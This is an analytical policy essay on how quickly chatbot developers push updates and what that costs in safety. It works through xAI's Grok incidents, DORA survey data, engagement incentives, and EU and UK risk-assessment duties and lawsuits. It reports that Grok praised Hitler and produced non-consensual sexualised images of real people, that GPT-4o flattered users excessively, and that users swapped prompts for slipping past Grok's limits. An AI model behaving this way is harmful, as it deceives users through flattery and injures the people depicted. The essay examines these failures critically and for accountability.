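The developers emphasize quick repair most. After users found the February 2025 instruction that protected Musk and Trump, xAI's Igor Babuschkin wrote that "we immediately reverted it", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI ended its review by promising to "keep moving quickly to fix issues and prevent harm". If xAI had required a two-week review of every edit, including reversions, the February instruction would have stayed in place for two more weeks.

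A developer can update quickly without weakening guardrails by treating rollbacks differently from other updates. Going back to a version that has already run safely needs little review, but a newly written fix can introduce new faults. One of xAI's hurried edits in July 2025 removed an instruction not to repeat hateful material from the thread. OpenAI also warns in its review that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a good reason to test even a one-line fix.

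### Twelve large updates or 365 small ones?

Suppose one developer releases twelve large updates a year, each with a 5% risk of a day-long failure, while another releases a small update every day, each with a 0.5% risk of an hour-long failure.

| | Twelve large updates | 365 small updates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per update | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected failures a year | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Length of each failure | 24 hours | 1 hour |
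| Expected hours of faulty service a year | 14.4 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 46% | 84% |

The daily schedule leads to three times as many failures as the monthly one, but only an eighth of the faulty hours. Together, thirty small daily updates have a 14% chance of causing at least one failure, compared with 5% for a single monthly update.

The whole advantage comes from quick detection and repair. If each small failure lasted eight hours, the yearly total would be 14.6 hours, slightly more than on the monthly schedule. If each lasted 16 hours, as Grok's did in July 2025, the total would be 29 hours, about twice that of the monthly schedule.

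Counting hours also leaves out harm that a repair can't undo. Let $a$ be the harm a failure does however quickly it ends, and $b$ the further harm it does in each hour. For $n$ updates a year, each with a probability $p$ of a failure lasting $t$ hours, the expected yearly harm is

$$H = np\,(a + bt)$$

The two schedules do equal harm when

$$0.6\,(a + 24b) = 1.825\,(a + b) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 10b$$

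So daily updates do less harm only if the fixed part of a failure is no worse than the harm from about ten more hours of the same fault. Excessive flattery probably meets that condition, because an hour of it will do most users little harm. A bot that undresses people in photographs may not meet it. A single picture of a schoolgirl can reach her classmates within minutes, and a repair an hour later protects only people who haven't yet been targeted. If the first few outputs do most of the damage, preventing failures matters more than fixing them quickly.

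The figures for the daily schedule are optimistic as well. In the survey behind DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), only 8.5% of respondents said that 2% or less of their changes failed. About 21% usually restored service within an hour, and more than 40% needed at least a day. Few software teams could therefore match the second developer, even though their failures are usually easier to notice than a change in a chatbot's attitude.

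### DORA's evidence on speed and stability

DORA has studied this question for more than a decade. Its 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA measures speed by how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned fixes.

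DORA calls the supposed trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". It sorted respondents into seven groups based on speed, stability and other measures such as burnout and product performance. Two groups, totaling 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable, while two others, totaling 17%, were slow and unstable. Another 15% worked on teams that were stable but released changes slowly.

These results refute the claim that fast teams must be unstable. They don't show that a slow team can speed up without more failures, because good tools and tests may make a team both fast and stable. DORA's definitions also bias the result slightly by counting quick recovery as part of speed, so a team that releases often but takes days to repair its mistakes gets a lower speed score.

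The findings on AI-assisted development look more like a trade-off. In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability.

DORA then tested the argument that quick fixes make up for extra failures. If they did, instability should have done less damage among people who used AI heavily. DORA found no evidence of this, and instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This directly challenges the case for speed, although it comes from a one-time survey in which people rated their own work.

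DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to calculating the return on investment, puts a price on the problem in a worked example. A company makes 50 releases a year, 5% of them fail, and each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour. After it adopts AI, it makes 56 releases and 6% fail. The yearly cost of downtime is the product of these figures:

$$50 \times 0.05 \times 4 \times \$100{,}000 = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

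$$56 \times 0.06 \times 4 \times \$100{,}000 = \$1{,}344{,}000$$

With 12% more releases, the company has 34% more downtime. About $120,000 of the extra $344,000 comes from making more releases at the old failure rate, and the other $224,000 comes from the rise in that rate.

The company still comes out ahead in the same guide, because six additional features bring in almost $1 million a year and the time developers save is worth far more. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA doesn't treat the extra downtime as a reason to delay adopting AI. All of these numbers are assumptions that DORA invites companies to replace with their own. The calculation also includes only costs to the company. A chatbot developer could get a positive result the same way, by leaving out the large losses to the people in the pictures.

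DORA regards the rise in instability as a temporary effect of learning to use AI. Harvey said he was not surprised that speed improved first. But DORA found the rise in two successive surveys, so its prediction that it will pass still needs evidence.

More worrying figures come from the analytics company Faros AI, which studied two years of data from about 22,000 developers. According to *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, an opinion article in Entrepreneur, the chance that a code change would cause an incident more than tripled, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells tools for measuring such things, and the figures don't show that the missing reviews caused the incidents. Still, they suggest that speed could weaken a guardrail without anyone intending it, because if developers write more code and the number of reviewers stays the same, some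 changes will go out unreviewed.

### How well does this apply to chatbots?

To prevent failures, DORA recommends small updates and strong version control, meaning a complete record of every change. This advice applies fairly well to chatbots. A full record of the text that reached Grok would have helped xAI spot the July 2025 fault, and perhaps prevent it.

The finding that fast teams can be stable is harder to apply to chatbots, because DORA defines failure narrowly, as a change that degrades the service and needs a repair, such as one that causes an outage. An outage annoys everyone who tries to use the service, but many users liked GPT-4o's flattery, and Grok was still answering promptly when it praised Hitler. A developer that failed to notice such problems could score very well on DORA's measures.

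DORA's evidence that small changes are safer also comes from ordinary software, where changing one line often affects only one function. A one-line prompt edit can affect every reply, so the length of an edit is a poor predictor of its effects.

Hostile users further weaken the comparison between chatbots and other software. A faulty chatbot can get worse because people talk about it, unlike a faulty payment page, so even a team that usually makes repairs quickly may find that most of the damage comes in the first hour.

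### What growth rewards

Companies decide how fast to release updates and how much to spend on safety partly based on what they measure. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that, in meeting after meeting in 2025, Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok.

Measuring success by time spent makes many guardrails look like losses. Suppose a user who gets a refusal leaves after 20 seconds, while one who gets a picture stays for three minutes. Each refusal then reduces time spent by 160 seconds, whether or not it was right. The version that refuses less will score higher in every comparison, so the guardrail can weaken without anyone ordering staff to weaken it.

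The instructions for Grok's companion characters show the same aim more openly. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained the text for Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character. It told the bot to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion's instructions suggested filling a lull in the conversation with a question or a story. xAI deliberately wrote these lines to keep people talking.

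The image scandal also did not obviously hurt Grok's popularity. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than on the same days of December, according to the research company Sensor Tower. The app, which had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's list of free apps, rose into the top ten.

Siddiqui and colleagues connect the growth to publicity from the scandal, but Musk's promotion of a new model at the time may also have contributed. When X first restricted the public bot's image generation to paying users, the separate app still made images for free, so some people may have downloaded it for that reason. Downloads also don't show how long people kept using the app. A manager looking only at growth in January would have seen little reason for regret, but the legal costs came later.

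### Who was there to say no?

xAI also had few people working on safety. Siddiqui and colleagues report, citing two people, that its AI safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as people using the app to build cyberweapons. Checking Grok's ordinary replies for hatred, or its pictures for consent, is different work. The figure therefore doesn't mean that only three people at xAI and X dealt with harmful content of any kind.

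A few senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, weeks before the image-editing button appeared. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that any of them would have stopped the launch.

Devin Kim, who worked at xAI, testified that three people worked on safety, which is broadly consistent with the Post's figure. In Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he claims that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritize safety. The similar number in the lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon is weaker support. Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* reports that both suits rely heavily on news investigations, so the states may be repeating the Post's figure.

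Musk has answered such criticism by arguing that safety is everybody's job at his companies and doesn't need its own department. That can work if every engineer has to pass the same tests and someone has the authority to stop a release. At X, safety staff reportedly struggled even to find the right xAI team to contact. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one building software to detect abuse and protect children, which suggests that it also saw a gap.

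Meta has tried to speed up its risk reviews. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones.

In principle, this saves reviewers' time for the updates that need it, but a risky update could be misclassified as safe. An engineer filling in such a form for Grok's July 2025 update might honestly have described it as routine code maintenance with no new model, and an automatic system could easily have approved it. For a chatbot, the system would need to examine the text that reaches the model and a sample of the new replies, as well as the engineer's description.

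Competition doesn't always prevent delay. In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the company delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The example supported his argument at the time that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in citing it. Even so, Meta apparently chose to wait despite heavy pressure from rivals.

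### Haste or a deliberate choice?

Grok's guardrails may be weak because xAI wanted stronger ones but didn't take the time to build or test them, or because it wanted a bot with few restrictions. A slower release schedule would help only in the first case.

xAI has shown signs of haste. In 2025, it advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer, and work regularly ran into nights and weekends. When several founders left, Musk said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The July 2025 failure is also consistent with haste if, as xAI says, it brought the old instructions back unintentionally.

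But xAI had written those instructions itself. Four days after disabling the bot, xAI also restored a line encouraging politically incorrect claims. From the start, the company had marketed Grok as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems refuse. Fortune described Grok as having an "Unhinged Mode" and fewer guardrails than some competitors, which Musk presented as part of making the bot "maximally truth-seeking".

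The evidence that weaker guardrails were a choice is strongest for sexual material. xAI originally told several teams to skip such content when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model wouldn't learn to make it. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that the company had changed that practice by summer 2025. An employee who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Another said that the team working on speech regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Changes like these take many people months of work, so they are unlikely to be an oversight in a hurried release.

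Futurism reports that a former xAI employee told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk wanted a more unhinged model because he saw safety as a form of censorship. The claim about safety is an exaggeration, since xAI had a small safety team and published some test results. The claim about Musk is one person's reading of his motives, but it fits the company's marketing and its changes to training.

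Virginia makes the same argument in its lawsuit, calling weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". It cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. Somebody chose to include the line about those words, and there is an innocent reason to do so, because people often call adult women girls and a bot that refused every such request would be annoying. But in a tool that sexualises pictures, the same line is an instruction to discount one of the few warnings the model gets that someone may be underage.

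xAI rejects the accusation. In a statement issued under its newer name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither this nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" for misusing the tool and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections. Musk has said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that its adult setting allows only partial nudity of imaginary adults.

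xAI could want a bot that draws sexual images of imaginary adults and still want to protect real people. No published evidence shows that anyone at xAI wanted sexual images of children. But to allow the first kind of image and prevent the others, xAI needed a guardrail that could distinguish them, and X launched the editing button without one that worked. The danger was already public, so haste is a poor excuse. Most plausibly, xAI chose to be permissive about sexual content and accepted the resulting risk to real people.

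If X had waited until March to release the same button with the same rules, users could have made the same pictures then. By comparison, a few hours of testing on hostile threads might have stopped the July 2025 update.

Rushing updates is also more dangerous when guardrails are weak. A developer with strong guardrails can make an occasional mistake without causing much harm, but xAI made frequent edits while its guardrails were weak.

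## What must a platform assess by law before it changes a chatbot?

The European Union and Britain both require platforms to assess the risks of certain changes before releasing them. Both duties already applied when X opened Grok's image editing to all users in December 2025. EU and British regulators began investigating in January 2026 whether X had complied, and by early December neither had announced even a provisional finding.

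### The two duties

In the EU, the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to "very large online platforms", a status X has had since April 2023. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and serious harm to people's well-being, at least once a year and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that X had to send the Commission a report on such functions before deploying them.

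Britain's Online Safety Act, which the media regulator Ofcom enforces, requires platforms to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to update it before making any significant change to the design or operation of their service. A similar duty covers harm to children. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) dates the duty on illegal content from 16 March 2025, the month Grok began answering in X threads. The duty was therefore in force before the May prompt edit, the July code update and the December launch.

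Neither duty prescribes a particular test or sets a failure rate that would block a release. Ofcom's director of enforcement, George Lusty, said when announcing a case against Meta in October 2026 that nobody would launch a new car "without testing it properly". But a car has to pass set tests, while a platform only has to write an assessment that it can defend. A company could list hate speech as a risk, describe its filters and rate the danger as low without testing the new version on a single prompt. A regulator might well find that insufficient, but probably not until after the launch.

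### Would a prompt edit count?

The EU duty applies to new functions with a critical impact, while the British one applies to any significant change. Neither regulator has decided a case about a prompt edit or a replacement model, so the answers below are only interpretations of the legal wording.

| Change | EU duty | British duty |
|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt edit | Probably not, because it adds no function | Only if it has a large effect on the replies |
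| New model behind the same button | Arguable | Probably, if its behaviour differs noticeably |
| Editing of other people's photographs, with public results | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |

The image function is easy to classify. Ofcom's *Tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* gives "the launch of new AI tools" as an example of a significant update. A new model is harder to classify under EU law because it can change every reply, but a platform could argue that users have the same function as before.

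Prompt edits are the hardest case, because the length of an edit doesn't predict its effect. The platform has to know roughly what an edit does before it can decide whether the edit needs an assessment. A short automatic test could provide this information. For example, if the share of hateful replies rose above a set limit, the platform would treat the edit as significant regardless of its length.

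IT-Online reports that on 19 September 2025 the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok, including questions about the antisemitic posts in July. The Commission uses such requests to gather evidence, and sending one doesn't mean it thinks the platform broke the law.

### Is Grok part of X?

Both duties fall on X as a platform, so X's obligations depend on whether Grok is part of the platform. In Britain, this depends on where Grok's output appears. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that AI-generated content that users share on a social platform counts as user-generated, just like a post written by a person. Grok's public replies on X are therefore covered.

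The separate Grok app is mostly outside these rules. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that images a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally not covered unless they are pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see them. Grok could make the same picture from the same photograph in both places, and British law would require a risk assessment for only one of them. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate illegal images made in the app. (The people who make such images are a different matter. Since 6 February 2026, creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without consent has been unlawful in Britain.)

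In the EU, the dispute is about how far a platform's "related systems" extend. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) summarizes legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle's forthcoming study of the corporate and technical links between Grok and X. It identifies three variants of Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system. On that reading, X should have included Grok in its risk assessments.

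X's best counterargument would be that Grok has its own app and website, and that the Commission gave "very large" status to X and not to Grok. This argument has some merit for the app but almost none for a button on every picture on X or an account that replies in X's threads. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that X has deployed Grok on the platform in various ways since 2024. The Commission has also limited its case to Grok's functions within X, so it could win without deciding how the law classifies the app.

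### What X's risk reports left out

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. The reports' discussion of protecting minors mostly covered checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform, which does not protect a child whose photograph someone else alters.

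*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that X's 2026 report does discuss generative AI and acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But X mostly treated this as a risk from images made elsewhere, although its own chatbot had posted millions of sexualised images that winter. Vergnolle doesn't specify which years her three reports cover, but the two accounts are compatible, because a platform can discuss AI images in general without assessing its own chatbot, and an assessment of that kind gives nobody a reason to test the chatbot.

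The law also requires independent audits, which should expose such gaps. But Scott and Jahangir found that many auditors declined to judge areas regulators were already investigating, saying the regulators had better information. KPMG did this for parts of TikTok's audit, and Deloitte left out seven risks at the online marketplace Shein. This is understandable, but it removes the independent check from the areas that worry regulators most.

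### The investigations of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect users, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. One question was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom then announced an audit for February and March, in which its researchers would try out X and Grok with their own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

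On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X by setting aside the duties concerning children. It had found that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could still access some pornography, a flaw not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. X fixed the flaw, and Ofcom made no findings on those duties but reserved the right to return to them. Narrowing the case should speed it up, but for now Ofcom is no longer asking whether X assessed the risks to children before the launch.

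Ofcom is still examining X's compliance with its duties on illegal content and users' complaints. In its October update, Ofcom said it had been looking into issues including how X assessed the risk of illegal content and handled users' reports. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

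The European Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January. It wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it had not yet found that X broke the law. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* notes that opening proceedings does not predetermine the outcome. The Commission could have imposed interim measures if it thought X was doing too little. Opening proceedings also prevents national regulators in the EU from enforcing the Digital Services Act against the same suspected breaches, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026).

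This case is separate from an older one, in which the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US government has applied to support X.

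| Case | What the authority is examining or alleging | Provisional finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Grok on X | Whether X assessed and limited the risk of illegal content | None announced | None |
| European Commission, Grok on X | Whether X assessed, reported and reduced Grok's risks | None announced | None |
| European Commission, badges, advertising and data | Deceptive design and lack of transparency | Superseded by the decision | €120 million fine, which X is challenging |
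| Virginia and Oregon | Missing safeguards and misleading statements | Not applicable | None |

The older investigation took two years to produce a fine. At that pace, the Grok case would end in January 2028, by which time X could have changed the chatbot's instructions hundreds of times.

### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. The lawsuits concern how the companies designed Grok and what they told the public about it, and don't depend on a duty to assess changes in advance.

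Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. According to Rankin, the state calls X's January statements about restricting edits of real people "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make such images with the separate app and website. It also alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits, and that the companies were slow to respond.

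Testing comes up only indirectly, and the closest claim concerns cuts to the team that tested Grok's safeguards. A small team makes poor testing more likely, but the states would need more evidence to show that the company skipped a particular test before the December launch.

The company blames users for the abuse. It says that when people try to break Grok's safeguards to make non-consensual images, it acts against their accounts and notifies the police, and that they should be prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law". This response doesn't address the complaint that some users had no need to get around the safeguards.

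Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits from the violations and a court order against further ones. It would need to prove about 54,800 violations for the penalties to match the EU's fine of €120 million ($137 million). The total will depend heavily on whether a court counts violations by image, affected consumer or misleading statement. Companies may respond to such cases by promising less about their guardrails, which would reduce their legal exposure but leave the public knowing less about those guardrails.

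### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Regulation 2026/1744, which ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock* (2026) dates to July, added the ban to the EU's AI Act. Before the ban, the EU treated nudification mainly as a problem of content, privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026).

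The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes the ban that lawmakers agreed on in May. A company may not sell a system designed to make such material, or any other system that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also covers people who use AI systems for this purpose. For a general chatbot such as Grok, the rule on safety measures matters most.

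A duty to assess changes concerns what a platform did before a release. Launching without an assessment breaks the duty even if the release is harmless, and a platform that complies can still launch something harmful. Under the ban, even an excellent assessment is no defence if the safeguards are inadequate. The size of the change doesn't matter either, so if a one-line prompt edit disables the only effective safeguard, the system breaks the ban as soon as the edit goes live, even if nobody would have called the edit significant.

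However, the ban doesn't make every bad image a violation. According to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its members wanted in March to exempt systems with "effective" safety measures, but the May agreement refers to "reasonable" ones. A regulator would judge effectiveness mainly by results, but a reasonable safeguard can sometimes fail. If users made 10,000 forbidden requests a day and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, ten images would still get through. The company would have to show that its filter was reasonable anyway, and its best evidence would be test results from before the release, so the ban can also encourage testing.

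The EU ban on sexualized deepfakes covers only a small part of what can go wrong with a chatbot. It doesn't apply to hate speech or flattery, and it may not apply to many of Grok's images from January. Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026) describes the forbidden material as showing identifiable people naked, in sexual acts or with intimate parts of their bodies visible. An ordinary bikini picture might not qualify, even though the images that provoked the ban included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle such cases.

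Supporters and critics disagree about whether the EU needed a new rule. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped draft the ban, argued that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He wanted to ban the technology rather than reprimand platforms, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle asks whether enforcing the existing law vigorously would have been better.

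The first day partly supported her doubts. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge a law, though, and a large company with customers and revenue in Europe has more to lose than an anonymous website. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they had assessed and reduced the risk of spreading nudification apps.

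### Have the duties changed how platforms release updates?

There is some evidence that the law has changed platforms' procedures, though little of it concerns X. In 2026, five of six platforms promised to tell Ofcom whenever they updated a risk assessment before a significant change, according to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*. The Act doesn't require this. Ofcom (2026) also reports that Snapchat improved its risk assessment after enforcement action. These changes in procedure don't show that an assessment has ever delayed a launch or made a new function safer.

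The Commission questioned X about Grok in September 2025, about three months before X launched the image-editing function, so X knew that the regulator was watching. It still launched the function without an effective guardrail to stop users from undressing strangers in images.

Regulators had more influence after the harm had occurred. X restricted Grok's image generation within days of Ofcom's first contact, although public anger and temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia probably contributed. Ofcom also obtained changes to the separate Grok service, although its powers there are limited. The company blocked British users from making images of real people in revealing clothes, and later stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with those users.

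Some of the clearest improvements also apply after content is published. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected hate and terror content in Britain within 24 hours on average. X met that target in its first quarterly figures, but Ofcom remained concerned about whether it was removing the illegal material.

This comparison may understate how well the duties work, because the public will probably never hear about a dangerous function that a company drops after assessing it. But slow enforcement makes the duties less effective. Downloads of the Grok app rose during the scandal in January 2026, whereas any fine over Grok will come at least a year later. A company that cares mostly about growth may accept a later fine in return for more downloads now.

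Ofcom's investigation of Meta will test the duty more directly. In May 2026, Meta launched Instants, an Instagram feature for sharing content that disappears once viewed. Ofcom opened a case in October over whether Meta had properly assessed the risks before the launch. Meta told NDTV that it had analysed the risks and briefed Ofcom several times beforehand (*UK Regulator Probes Meta's Instagram Instants, 1st Under Online Safety Act*). Ofcom's announcement doesn't allege that Instants caused a scandal like Grok's, so the case could show whether a platform can be penalised for an inadequate assessment alone. Even in this case, Ofcom began investigating five months after the launch.
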